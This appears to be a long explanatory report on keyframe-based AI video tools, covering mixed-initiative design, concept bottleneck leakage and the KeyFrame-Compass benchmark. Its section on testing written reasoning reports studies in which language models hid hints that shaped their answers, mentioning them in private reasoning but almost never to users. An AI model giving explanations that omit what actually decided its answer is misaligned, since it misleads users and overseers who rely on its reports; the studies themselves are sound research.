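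Sentient Sketchbook is a tool for designing strategy game maps. While the designer draws, it shows up to twelve alternative maps at the edge of the window. It generates half of them to improve some measured quality of the map and the other half to look different from it. The designer can swap one in or go on drawing. Five game professionals, all acquaintances of the researchers, used the suggestions in 15 of 24 sessions. They mostly chose quality improvements, usually to fine-tune a nearly finished map, and chose the different-looking maps mainly early on. Designers who had planned a layout in advance had no use for the suggestions. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the suggestions improved the maps.

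Sentient Sketchbook never stops to ask the user anything. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a system four choices: stay silent, ask, assist or act. Assisting means offering information, a suggestion or a draft that the user may reject. By that definition, a storyboard could be assistance rather than a question. A video tool could show the keyframes and begin rendering, and the user could interrupt if she saw something wrong. She could ignore the keyframes without delaying the rendering, but a late correction would waste some of it.

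*MOSAAIC* (Issak, Rezwana and Harteveld, 2025) reviews 172 papers and divides control into autonomy, initiative and authority. Autonomy is the ability to choose one's own creative actions, initiative is the ability to contribute proactively, and authority is the power to make decisions and direct the process. Each can belong to the person, the AI or both. In a film tool that draws keyframes on request and waits for approval, the user and the model share autonomy, since the model chooses much of what is in the pictures, but the user keeps initiative and authority. *MOSAAIC* applies its scheme to six existing systems and gives ChatGPT these same three ratings. Five of the six systems share autonomy, three share initiative and only two share authority. Those two are for improvisation, one in dance and one in music, where there is no finished work to approve.

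Two of the researchers assigned these ratings from published descriptions of the systems, so the ratings cover who may decide, not whether the output follows the decision. Issak and colleagues suggest that the AI can adjust the balance, for example to suit the person's workload, or the person can configure it. They say it is still unclear how to choose the best balance for a given system. In *Gamification of Control in Co-Creativity through Design Cards* (2026), they summarise a later version of the framework with 13 attributes, including trust, friction and time. This version gives designers more to consider, but Horvitz's thresholds are still the more definite guide to when a tool should stop.

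*A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* covers 62 papers published between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 28 described systems that gave users no control, meaning that they could not alter or remove what the AI had added, while 16 described systems that gave limited control and 18 described systems that gave full control. Some of the systems without user control were for live improvisation, where the lack of control is part of the task. Users in many of the studies wanted more control, and some would have given up part of a tool's expressive range to get it. In one study, 8 of 16 participants said they liked that the AI left decisions to them. This is good evidence of what people prefer, but it doesn't show that their decisions improved the work.

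The review also reports that it is hard to tell when someone wants help. The developers of a storytelling robot for children suggested that it should offer ideas only when a child seemed lost or had been silent for a long time. Another team found that a time-based measure of insecurity was not a good enough trigger for offering help. In another study, writers found suggestions useful when they saw the system as a source of ideas, but distracting when they saw it as a transcriber.

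### When the person cannot judge the answer

When LookOut prompted a user to say whether she wanted to schedule a meeting, she could answer easily because she already knew. At a checkpoint in a film tool, the user has to judge whether six pictures will lead to the film she has in mind, which means inspecting them, noticing what is wrong and imagining the 714 frames she can't see. Horvitz's formula has no separate term for how well she does this. The value of 0.7 for asking when the keyframes are wrong is based on the assumption that she would notice.

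To include her judgement in the invented example, suppose she spots a bad set of keyframes with probability d and never rejects a good set. If she misses the problem, the tool renders the wrong film, worth 0.2. Subtracting 0.15 for the time she spent checking, the same as when the keyframes were right, leaves 0.05. Asking when the keyframes are wrong is then worth 0.7d + 0.05(1 − d).

If she catches 80% of bad sets, the tool should ask when p is between 0.34 and 0.71, a smaller range than before. If she catches half, the range shrinks to between 0.49 and 0.54. If she catches fewer than about 46%, asking is never the best choice, whatever the value of p. These figures depend on the invented utilities, but with any utilities, the case for stopping to show people the work gets weaker as they get worse at finding faults. Experiments are needed to measure how many faults people find, and a designer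 who assumes perfect answers will put in too many checkpoints.

In creative work, G may also change. Suppose one keyframe shows the dog lying down at a distance, and the user likes this better than what she had planned. The picture didn't match what she wanted until she saw it. One of the designers who used Sentient Sketchbook described something similar: "Suddenly the tool starts pushing you to places you didn't really consider." The formula doesn't include the benefit of a checkpoint that gives the user a better idea, or the loss when she drifts away from her own idea without noticing, as may have happened to one participant in Wang and Pushkarna's study.

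A tool can leave her less to judge by asking what she intends instead of asking about its pictures. She can answer "Should the dog stop before it comes to her?" without inspecting anything, much like LookOut's question about the meeting. Such questions wouldn't help with the collar missing from the fifth keyframe, because the tool could only ask about that fault if it had already flagged it as possible.

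## Are the steps that people can read the steps that decide the result?

Spotting every fault in six keyframes would not help a user if something else determined the film. Researchers call a visible step faithful to the degree that it reflects what determines the output. Much of the work on faithfulness comes from interpretability, the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs. Two kinds of system studied in that field resemble a keyframe pipeline: classifiers that work through a layer of named concepts, and language models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

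### Correcting a concept

Radiologists grade arthritis in a knee X-ray by looking for signs such as bone spurs and a narrow gap between the bones. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built networks that do this in two stages. The first stage, g, turns the X-ray x into scores for ten such signs, or concepts, ĉ = g(x). The second, f, predicts the grade from those scores alone, ŷ = f(ĉ), which makes the concepts a bottleneck for information about the X-ray.

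Models with the bottleneck were about as accurate as ordinary networks. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the best versions had a typical error of 0.42, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. In a second task, naming a bird's species from 112 attributes such as wing colour, the best version was wrong 19.9% of the time and the ordinary network 17.5%.

A person can intervene by changing one intermediate step and rerunning what follows. If the model reports a bone spur where there is only a smudge, the radiologist can correct that score, and the second stage produces a new grade. Correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues copied these corrections from recorded labels, without a radiologist taking part, so a person would need to know the right values to get the same gain.

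Whether editing a concept changes the grade depends on how the network is connected. Some networks predict the concepts and the grade separately from the same X-ray, so editing a concept has no effect on the grade. Others pass both the concepts and the X-ray to the second stage. Removing a bone spur from the concepts then has some effect, but the second stage may still detect the spur in the X-ray. Even when the second stage receives only the concepts, correcting them doesn't always improve the grade. When Koh and colleagues put little weight on accurate concepts during training, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse.

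### What 0.71 and 0.73 can hide

This happens because of leakage, which is information that reaches the output through or around a readable step without being visible in it. Suppose a model has to tell ducks from geese in a set of photographs, half of each, and its only concept is "has wings". Every bird in the set has wings, so the concept doesn't help tell them apart, and a model restricted to it would be right half the time.

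But the first stage outputs a probability rather than a yes or no. During training, it can learn to output 0.71 for a duck and 0.73 for a goose, while the second stage learns to answer "goose" above 0.72, so the model always gets the species right. A person reading the concept sees nothing wrong, since both numbers mean that the bird probably has wings. If she corrects the value to 1 for every bird, since they all have wings, the model labels every duck a goose and its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

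*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model has beyond the best that the true concepts would allow, which is 50 percentage points here. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it as information instead. Their score for a concept is

I(ĉ; y)/H(y) − I(c; y)/H(y),

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer and I is the amount of it that a value removes. Choosing between equal numbers of ducks and geese takes one bit, the information in a coin toss. The true concept supplies none of it and the predicted value supplies all of it, so the score is 1, the maximum.

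Parisini and colleagues found something similar in a model they trained to report two yes-or-no concepts and to answer whether at least one was present. With weak supervision of the concepts, the model's values for the first concept resembled the final answer more than the concept itself. In another test, two models that classified pictures of simple 3D shapes both scored 100% on the concepts and the task. When the researchers replaced all the concepts with their true values, one model did as well as a second stage trained on true concepts, and the other scored 67 percentage points lower.

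Some of the hidden information is not useful. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) tested whether a bottleneck's concept values contained information about the scene's orientation, which the bottleneck had no concept for and did not need. The values still removed about a fifth of the uncertainty about orientation, because training rewards each value for containing its concept but does nothing to keep out other information.

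### Whether to close the leak

Either rounding the concepts to 0 or 1 or training the two stages separately stops the duck-and-goose trick. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists both among the proposed remedies. Almudévar and colleagues instead penalise any information in a value beyond its concept. At the strictest setting, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5% on a standard set of small photographs and from 99.9% to 24.9% on pictures of a robot arm's objects. They do not consider this a defect, because the extra accuracy came from information that people reading the concepts could not see.

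Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) disagrees in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and people will not use a model that is far less accurate than it could be. With only 22 concepts for identifying birds, a model designed to prevent leakage got 47.6% of species right. A model with 500 additional unlabelled values got 73.3%, and correcting its concepts still improved its answers. This result required an extra training penalty for mistakes the model makes after someone has corrected all the concepts. With the penalty, the leaky model shared an average of 4.3 of its five most important inputs for each species with the non-leaky model, about as many as two copies of the non-leaky model shared with each other. Without the penalty, it shared 2.0.

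People seldom correct everything, however. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained bird models with Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty and corrected 50 concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. In 91.2% of those orders, the model at some point did worse than with no corrections. Penalising each harmful correction during training reduced the figure to 51.4%. The harm was usually small, but it came from accurate corrections. The second stage had learned to use the concepts, including their typical errors, together with the unlabelled values, and a correction changed a concept but left the unlabelled values as they were.

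This dispute matters for creative tools because a user who repaints one of six keyframes is making a partial correction, and no list of keyframes completely describes a film.

### Bottlenecks inside generators

*Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail and colleagues, 2024) puts a concept layer inside image generators. No list of labels can describe everything in a picture, so the design adds an unlabelled channel for the rest, and a training penalty pushes the layer and the channel to carry different information. Editing concepts was in some cases ten times as effective at steering the output as the methods it was compared with. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds such layers to finished generators without retraining them and improves on earlier results by about 25% on average.

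A single layer of this sort is a poor fit for diffusion models, which remove noise step by step. *Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* points out that working over a sequence of steps limits what one bottleneck can explain or control. It proposes removing noise from the concepts instead of from pixels.

Text generators need the same protection against an unlabelled side channel. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), the full model recognised topics almost as accurately as a model trained only for that task, and raising its "sport" value produced text about sport. In a version without the module meant to keep topics out of the side channel, steering worked about as often as it would by chance.

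*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these experiments, Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs with more than 33,000 named concepts. Its benchmark scores were within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. By the company's measures, larger versions made more of their predictions through the named concepts.

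In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a model's mistakes by editing those concepts. They gave Steerling-8B descriptions of patients and asked it to pick out the ones in danger. It missed 85 of 132 dangerous cases written by a physician. The best edit to the danger-related concepts was, surprisingly, to switch them off. This fixed 17 of the missed cases but broke 25 of the 47 that the model had got right. Editing random concepts fixed 26 and broke 29, and the difference between the two edits could easily be chance. Guide Labs took its concepts from general web text, code, mathematics and academic writing, so purpose-built medical ones might work better. But changing a labelled value doesn't necessarily have the effect that the label suggests.

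Reading a model's internal state can be much easier than changing what the model does. Basu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal values of an ordinary language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Given one dangerous case and one harmless one, the classifier ranked the dangerous one higher 98% of the time. The model's own answers caught only 45% of the dangers. When the researchers shifted its internal values in the direction that separated caught cases from missed ones, they corrected at most 19 of 79 misses.

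### Testing written reasoning

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. The model may reach the answer without using this reasoning, because it still has the original question when it writes the answer. The chain of thought may therefore not show how the model reached its answer, even though it is in plain words and gives reasons.

Three tests can show whether the steps people can read decide the result. Suppose a model is asked when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and takes 85 minutes. The model writes that an hour after 14:40 is 15:40, that another 25 minutes makes 16:05, and that the train therefore arrives at 16:05.

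- Cut the reasoning short after the first line and ask for the answer. If it is still 16:05, the model did not need to write the second line.
- Insert a mistake by changing 15:40 to 15:50, then let the model continue. A model that relies on the text should answer 16:15. If it answers 16:05, it has either ignored the line or silently corrected it.
- Plant a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is 16:20. If the answer changes to 16:20 and the reasoning never mentions the professor, the text has left out what decided the result.

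Tamera Lanham and colleagues used the first two tests in 2023 and found that models relied on their written reasoning far more in some tasks than in others. In the same year, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a biased prompt could change a model's reasoning and answer without the bias being mentioned in the reasoning. Later models, trained to reason at length, also left hints that had influenced them out of their written reasoning.

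Whether people can read the steps that decide the result depends heavily on which text they see. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared the private reasoning of open models with the answers they then gave the user. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned a hint it had been given in 93.0% of its reasoning and 0.0% of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. A person who saw only the answer and its explanation would almost never learn about the hint. These figures are uncertain because someone has to decide what counts as a mention. One automatic grader rated 69.7% of the cases faithful and another rated 82.6% faithful, and they disagreed most about hints that invited the model to flatter the user.

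*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with pictures. Four models worked on 1,200 visual problems by asking a separate tool to mark up the image, for example by circling an object, and then reasoning from the result. When the researchers replaced the marked-up image with a plausible but wrong one, the models changed between 32.7% and 54.2% of their answers. Some of those answers might have changed on any second attempt, but accuracy also fell, by around 14 percentage points on 3D scenes, so the models were evidently using the pictures.

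Even so, correct pictures often didn't help. GPT-5.5 got 50.2% of the problems right by reasoning in words and 44.6% with the marked-up images. The models' edit instructions were nearly always sensible, but the tool often drew the edits badly, scoring about 0.6 out of 1 for following the instructions. The models also still had the original image, so even a good drawing could add only limited information. A wrong step can therefore hurt results even in a system where a correct step doesn't improve them, so developers need to measure both effects.

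### What goes around a keyframe

Training strongly encourages a video generator to use the keyframes it receives. Engineers train such generators on real clips, with frames from those clips as the keyframes, so a model that ignored the keyframes would make worse predictions. Training for written reasoning commonly rewards a correct final answer, however the model reached it. In this respect, a keyframe has a firmer causal role than a chain of thought, although the generator may not follow it closely.

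Codes like 0.71 and 0.73 also seem less likely in keyframes. Such a code can develop only if the stage that writes the value and the stage that reads it learn it together. STAGE and Captain Cinema did not train their image and video models together, so the image models were not rewarded for encoding hidden information in their pictures. If developers begin to train the two models jointly to produce better films, such codes could develop. Even without them, the generator may react to visible details that people easily overlook, such as a slight blur on the dog's paw that suggests it is already moving.

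The bigger leak is the information that reaches the film without passing through the keyframes. In a concept bottleneck, the output f(ĉ) depends only on the predicted concepts ĉ. A film is f(K, P, ε), so it depends on the prompt P and the starting noise ε as well as the keyframes K. Koh and colleagues warned about this arrangement, in which the second stage has another source for the same information. If a user repaints a coat in a keyframe, the new coat can therefore still conflict with the prompt, which the user never sees in STAGE.

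The contributions can be separated, at least in principle. For any feature Y of the film, the uncertainty that remains once the keyframes are known is

H(Y | K) = I(Y; P | K) + H(Y | K, P).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that the prompt resolves, and the second is the uncertainty left to the noise. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 films from the same six keyframes. Half the prompts call for the dog to hesitate, half call for it to trot straight over, and 90% of the films in each group follow the prompt. The keyframes leave one full bit of uncertainty about whether the dog hesitates. The prompt resolves 0.53 bits of it, and the noise resolves the other 0.47. A user who approved all six keyframes would not have approved either version of this moment, even though it is central to the film.

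The noise fills in whatever nobody decided but, unlike the prompt, contains no hidden plan. Sampling new noise can produce a different film from the same pictures.

### Where the comparisons break down

Correcting a concept makes sense because the concept has a true value. A radiologist, for example, can check whether there is a bone spur. A keyframe has no true value apart from what the user wants, which may change when she sees it. This makes improvement harder to measure, since there is no recorded label to compare the film against.

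A keyframe is also a weak bottleneck compared with the knee model's ten scores, all of which a person can read. A 1280 by 720 picture has 921,600 pixels, which together fix the breed of the dog, the time of day and the tiles on the platform, whether or not anyone chose them. Because it holds so much detail, a keyframe specifies far more of the result than ten scores could, but the user can't check it nearly as thoroughly.

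A picture also doesn't show why it looks the way it does. If the dog has no collar in the fifth keyframe, the user can't tell whether the plan called for the woman to take it off or the image model left it out by mistake. A chain of thought would at least include a reason. Showing the user descriptions like those that K2V's planner writes would help distinguish planned changes from mistakes, but only if the descriptions were faithful, and the doubts about written reasoning apply to them too.

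The tests for written reasoning carry over quite well, however. The easiest is to remove steps, which O'Mahony and colleagues did by running K2V with only the first and last keyframes. The score fell, so the middle keyframes had some effect on the result. Recolouring the flower was equivalent to inserting a mistake, and the video reproduced the change.

A tester could plant a hint by adding "at dusk" to the prompt after the user has approved six daylight keyframes. If the scene darkens between keyframes, the prompt has changed the film without changing the storyboard. The tester should generate the film with and without the hint from the same starting noise, and also generate the version without it several times from different noise. Otherwise, the tester could mistake darkening that would have happened anyway for an effect of the prompt.

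## Does the finished video follow its keyframes?

Recolouring the petals of one flower shows that a video generator can follow an edited keyframe, but not how often generators do so or what happens to the rest of the video when they do. KeyFrame-Compass, a benchmark from July 2026, measures both by scoring videos from nine models on how closely they follow the keyframes they were given and on other aspects of quality.

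The benchmark has 386 test cases, each with 3, 6, 9 or 12 keyframes. In 61 cases, the model has to make a single continuous shot of 5 to 10 seconds. In the others, it has to make a video with several shots, lasting 5 to 10 seconds in 166 cases and 10 to 45 seconds in 159. About half the cases show daily life, and the rest are cinematic scenes or product videos.

Each case comes with two prompts. The minimal prompt gives the order of the keyframes, a short synopsis, the video's length, and whether it should have cuts. The detailed prompt adds instructions for every shot, such as the camera movement, the action and the sounds. It also specifies whether a keyframe should open the shot, close it or appear anywhere within it. For the film about the stray dog, only the detailed prompt would mention that the dog stops halfway across the platform.

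### How the benchmark scores a keyframe

The scoring software first finds each keyframe in the finished video. An image-recognition network, DINOv3, converts the keyframe and the video's frames into lists of numbers that represent what they show. The software picks the frame with the most similar list and accepts it as a match if the similarity is above 0.80, where 1 is the maximum. To set this threshold, the developers labelled 1,027 pairs of pictures by hand. They defined a match loosely, requiring the two pictures to share only one important subject, object or participant. At 0.80, the software wrongly accepted 5.3% of the pairs that didn't match and missed 6.4% of those that did.

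The benchmark then applies six measures:

- Presence is the share of keyframes that have a match in the expected part of the video. If five of six appear, the score is 0.83.
- Fidelity is how closely the matching frame resembles the keyframe. Similarity of content counts for 60% and similarity of pixels for 40%, and a missing keyframe scores zero. Because every match has a content similarity above 0.80, it earns at least 0.48 even if the pixels look nothing alike.
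- Order compares the sequence of the keyframes in the video with the sequence in the request.
- Timing applies only to detailed prompts. Suppose a keyframe is due at 6 seconds and the software looks for it between 4 and 8 seconds. If it appears at 6.5 seconds, it is a quarter of the way to the limit and scores 0.75. If the prompt allows the keyframe anywhere in a shot, any moment in that shot scores 1.
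- Persistence penalises a keyframe that flashes past or freezes on the screen. The software scores the two faults separately and keeps the lower score.
- Uniqueness checks that a keyframe doesn't keep coming back. If 9 of its 12 matching frames are together and the other 3 appear much later, the score is 0.75.

The order score uses Kendall's tau, which is the number of keyframe pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four keyframes make six pairs. If the video swaps two neighbouring keyframes, five pairs are right and one is wrong, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The benchmark converts tau to a scale from 0 to 1 by adding 1 and halving the result, which gives 0.83. A random order averages 0.5 on this scale, so a score near 0.5 is no evidence that the model followed the sequence.

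None of the six measures covers what happens between the keyframes, which the keyframes themselves don't specify. The benchmark has separate scores for the video's quality, its coherence, how well it follows the written instructions, and how well the sound fits the picture. For many of these scores, a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers a case-specific checklist based on eight frames per second of video.

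### The best copier came fourth

Six of the nine models generate sound as well as pictures. The main leaderboard compares them on 115 short cases and averages their scores over both kinds of prompt. It combines presence and fidelity into a keyframe fidelity score, and the other four keyframe measures into a temporal organisation score.

| Model | Overall | Keyframe fidelity | Video quality | Temporal organisation | Following instructions | Coherence |
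|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.850 | 0.859 | 0.931 | 0.935 |
| Gemini-Omni-Flash | 0.744 | 0.483 | 0.861 | 0.807 | 0.923 | 0.905 |
| Kling-3.0-Omni | 0.738 | 0.665 | 0.813 | 0.805 | 0.871 | 0.876 |
| LTX-2.3 | 0.659 | 0.855 | 0.557 | 0.899 | 0.721 | 0.680 |
| Wan2.7-I2V | 0.628 | 0.490 | 0.734 | 0.667 | 0.706 | 0.781 |
| daVinci-MagiHuman | 0.284 | 0.295 | 0.212 | 0.627 | 0.152 | 0.292 |

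LTX-2.3, an open model, copied the keyframes best but scored only 0.557 for video quality. Google's Gemini-Omni-Flash had the highest video quality, 0.861, and a keyframe fidelity of 0.483. The benchmark's developers describe this as a trade-off between following keyframes and producing natural video. But ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 came second on both scores and first overall, so the trade-off isn't strict.

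The overall ranking depends on how much the keyframes count. The benchmark multiplies keyframe fidelity by temporal organisation, then averages the product with four other scores (the table omits the one for sound), so this keyframe score makes up a fifth of the total. People who edit their keyframes by hand might well want it to count for more. If it made up half, Seedance would still lead with about 0.76, but LTX would rise from fourth to second with 0.70, and Gemini would fall from second to fourth with 0.61.

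### Slideshows and restaged scenes

With detailed prompts, LTX reproduced 97% of the keyframes in almost perfect order. It scored lower than Seedance on motion quality (0.518 versus 0.844) and physical plausibility (0.515 versus 0.919). Most of its transitions were coherent, but it sometimes jumped between neighbouring keyframes like a slideshow when they differed greatly in content, viewpoint or distance from the subject. Anything that moved fast could melt or dissolve between keyframes.

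Research on generating the frames between two images has found similar limits. *Motion Prior Distillation in Time Reversal Sampling for Generative Inbetweening* (2026) describes a method that works best when both images show the same object in one coherent movement, and works poorly when the second image introduces a new object or rearranges the scene. The film about the dog has both problems. The woman appears on the empty platform between the first and second keyframes, and the story moves onto a train between the third and fourth. A cut would handle the move to the train, and another keyframe could show the woman walking in.

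Some models have difficulty even reaching the second image. In *Destination-Conditioned Adaptation with Semantic-Geometric Alignment for Generative Inbetweening*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary image-to-video models are not designed to arrive at a particular frame. The video can drift away from that frame, or move unsteadily when the change is large, even though each frame looks realistic. Xu and colleagues improved the results by guiding the model towards the second image throughout the sequence.

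A model can also copy a reference image closely without keeping the subject consistent from other angles. *Beyond Copy-Paste* (2026) tested models that put a person or object from a reference image into a new video. The two that copied the reference most closely did well when the camera was near the reference's viewpoint, but the subject's appearance drifted at the angles in between. Such a model could match the dog in two keyframes and still change its markings as it turned around.

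Gemini-Omni-Flash failed in a different way. With detailed prompts, it reproduced only 62% of the keyframes, but it scored 0.907 for following the visual instructions, the same as Seedance. It often restaged the scene, keeping the framing, lighting and action close to the request, while the layout, characters and objects could look quite different. For example, the film might show a woman in a red coat kneeling beside a dog, as described, but not the same woman or dog as in the keyframe.

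That may be acceptable to someone who drew the keyframes to suggest a mood, but not to someone who based them on her own dog. A user of this model would probably have more success changing the text than repainting a picture, although the benchmark didn't test edits. Seedance kept much closer to the pictures. According to the benchmark's developers, it sometimes copied so strictly that it couldn't adapt a picture to its surroundings, and its transitions looked less natural as a result.

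### Why a fixed picture can hold back movement

Comparing different models can't show whether an image itself reduces movement, because the models differ in many other ways. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Motion in Image-to-Video Models via Adaptive Low-Pass Guidance*, compared two more closely matched models, the text-to-video and image-to-video versions of Wan 2.1. They generated videos from text, then gave the first frame of each video to the image-to-video version. The movement score fell 18.6%, from 39.4 to 32.1, while most measures of picture quality changed little.

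Choi and colleagues traced the lack of movement to fine detail in the input image. After just one of 50 denoising steps, the model's internal representation had already locked on to that detail, before any large movement could take shape. Blurring the image brought back movement but made the video match it less closely. They therefore blurred the image only in the early steps and used the sharp version afterward. This raised the movement score by an average of 33% across several models without lowering video quality.

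*Rebalancing Reference Frame Dominance to Improve Motion in Image-to-Video Models* (2026) attributes limited motion to later frames attending too heavily to the opening image. Its fix subtracts a number γ from the attention scores for that image during the early denoising steps. At γ = 0.6, the image's weight relative to the other frames falls to e^(−0.6), or about 55% of its usual value. In Wan 2.2, this setting raised the movement score from 51.7 to 64.8, while video quality fell only from 58.0 to 57.7. Strengthening attention to the opening image made videos more static, which is good evidence that this attention is part of the cause.

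Much of the trade-off therefore seems to come from how current models use an image, and developers could offer γ to users as a slider. But the score measures how much movement there is, not whether it is the right movement. A dog that hesitates should stand still for a moment, and turning the slider up could remove that pause.

Both studies used a single opening image. With several keyframes, the same effect might make the video stay close to one picture and then change quickly to the next, which would look like LTX's slideshows, but neither study tested this. There is some evidence that keyframes can disturb the movement between them. *Beyond Prompt Imitation* (2026) tested a smaller video model and reports that adding a keyframe brought movement closer to a reference video on average, but took it further away in a third to a half of the clips.

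### More keyframes and longer videos

In KeyFrame-Compass, models followed the written instructions less well when given more keyframes. With detailed prompts, the score fell from 0.849 for three keyframes to 0.818 for six and 0.756 for nine or twelve. The visual component fell from 0.861 to 0.682, while the sound component hardly changed. Twelve keyframes in a 10-second video leave less than a second for each, which gives the model little time to carry out a camera movement.

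The additional keyframes may not be the whole cause, because each one usually came with more instructions about the camera and the action. The comparison between prompts has a similar problem. All four commercial models scored 0.06 to 0.26 lower for visual instructions when the prompt was detailed, but a detailed prompt also gives the judge more requirements to check.

O'Mahony and colleagues found a different pattern when they used evenly spaced frames from real recordings as keyframes for a small version of Wan2.2. The score for physical realism rose steadily as they added keyframes, then levelled off once the frames had specified the motion. The two results are compatible, because frames from one recording are certain to fit together and the physics test had no camera instructions to follow. O'Mahony and colleagues recommend a few keyframes at carefully chosen moments. For the film about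 the dog, one or two more keyframes around the hesitation would probably be more useful than one for every second.

That 30-second film would be among the benchmark's longer cases. The developers tested only Seedance 2.0 and Kling-3.0-Omni on these, using agent modes that build a video in several passes. With detailed prompts, Seedance reproduced 74% of the keyframes, compared with 96% in short videos. At that rate, the video would typically omit one or two of the user's six pictures. Kling reproduced 88% with detailed prompts but only 55% with minimal ones. Writing out the shots evidently helped Kling use the pictures, so a user who supplied six good keyframes and a one-line synopsis could lose almost half of the keyframes.

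### Reading a storyboard grid

Some of the models accept only one image, so for these the developers arranged all the keyframes in a grid, like a comic page, which the model had to treat as a sequence. The commercial model Wan2.7 could generally do this, though it reproduced only about 61% of the keyframes. Four open models (Wan2.2, SkyReels-V2, HunyuanVideo 1.5 and daVinci-MagiHuman) reproduced fewer than 28%. They often showed the whole grid as a nearly still picture. Their order scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from a random sequence.

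The developers conclude that these models never learned to read grids, probably because their training data lacked suitable examples. An image-to-video model normally treats its input as the opening frame, so it is reasonable for the video to open on the grid. This is a narrower fault than an inability to follow keyframes, since Wan2.2 did follow several in K2V, where each had its own place in the input. SmartDirector also depends on how it encodes its keyframes.

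A newer open model has largely caught up with closed models. *OmniVBench* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 813 cases. Of these, 120 were storytelling tasks, including 45 in which the model had to turn a grid of four to nine panels into a continuous video. On the storytelling tasks as a whole, the open model MiniMax H3 scored 73.90 out of 100, compared with 73.97 for Seedance 2.5 and 75.11 for Gemini Omni. Four other open models scored between 37 and 47.

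The group also includes tasks that start from an existing video, so its average doesn't measure only how well models read grids. MiniMax H3 used a separate component to interpret the pictures and instructions before generation. This may be practical, but it adds another step where the user's storyboard could be misinterpreted.

### How far to trust the ranking

Some of the people who built KeyFrame-Compass are on the team that develops Kling, one of the models it tests. Kling came third on the main leaderboard, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. But the benchmark's developers chose the test cases, input formats and scoring weights, and changing the weights alone can move a model by two places.

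Gemini 3.1 Pro, which judges video quality, may favor Gemini-Omni-Flash because both are Google models. Gemini-Omni-Flash beat Seedance on video quality by only 0.011, and a slight bias could account for that. It would not explain LTX's low score, since Seedance and Kling, neither of which is a Google model, also did far better than LTX. Gemini 3.1 Pro also has some influence on the keyframe scores, because it divides each video into shots and assigns the keyframes to them. But the pictures are compared using DINOv3 and pixel measurements, and the difference in fidelity between LTX and Gemini-Omni-Flash is very large.

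Human judgements partly support the automatic scores. Twelve experts compared videos from five of the models on 60 cases, without knowing which model made each video. Three experts judged each pair. When a majority preferred one video, the automatic scores agreed 81% of the time on video quality and 84% on following instructions. The experts did not rate the six keyframe measures, so the evidence for those is mainly the hand-labelled pairs behind the matching threshold. Five models are also too few to confirm a ranking. The human and automatic rankings for video quality had a correlation of 0.90, but a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

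Newer models have come out since July. *One Shot, Any View* (2026) lists Seedance 2.5, Wan 3.0 and Kling 4.0 among current commercial systems, and *WanPE* (2026) uses LTX-2.5 for comparison. According to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 30 reference images, generates 30 seconds of video at once and lets users specify what happens at particular times. ByteDance acknowledges that complex motion and scenes with several interacting subjects still need work.

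*ORAV* (2026) used a different main judge, GPT-6 Astra, to compare five models on 380 tasks that combined image, video and audio references. Seedance 2.5 came first, Seedance 2.0 second and Kling-3.0-Omni last. This supports Seedance's lead over Kling, but the tasks did not specifically test keyframes, and the comparison included no Gemini video model.

In *DramaChain Bench* (2026), the newer Seedance 2.5 scored lower than 2.0 on individual shots of animated drama but higher on whole episodes. The comparison is small, with 39 pairs of shots and 14 pairs of episodes, and relies on automatic scores. One likely reason for the weaker shots is that version 2.5 follows prompts more literally and so reproduces their mistakes. If the user's fifth keyframe is missing the dog's collar, a model that follows its inputs more literally is more likely to leave the collar out of the film.

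## How much of a video do the keyframes leave undecided?

A video can score well on KeyFrame-Compass for its keyframes and still move in a way the user didn't want. To measure how much the keyframes leave undecided, researchers need to compare the whole result with a target video.

*Beyond Prompt Imitation* describes an experiment of this kind, called the oracle control ladder. An oracle here is a source that always gives the right answer. The researchers gave a small video model more and more true information about existing clips and measured how much closer its output came to the originals. Software took the keyframes directly from the target clip, so they were all correct and consistent with each other, which a user's own keyframes may not be.

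### The oracle control ladder

The main results cover 148 clips of three to five seconds, from 61 videos that users made with Seedance, Jimeng and Kling. The model used in the attempt to reproduce them, Wan2.1-VACE-1.3B, is small enough to run on one graphics card. It accepts text, keyframes and two kinds of guide video. A pose video shows each person as a moving stick figure. A depth video is a greyscale video in which each point's shade shows roughly how far it is from the camera.

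For every clip, a language model that can read pictures wrote a detailed caption of 80 to 120 words. The researchers scored the video that the small model made from this caption alone, then added visual information and scored the new video. Each score f runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the output matches the target. If f₀ is the score with the caption alone, the gap closure is

c = (f − f₀)/(1 − f₀).

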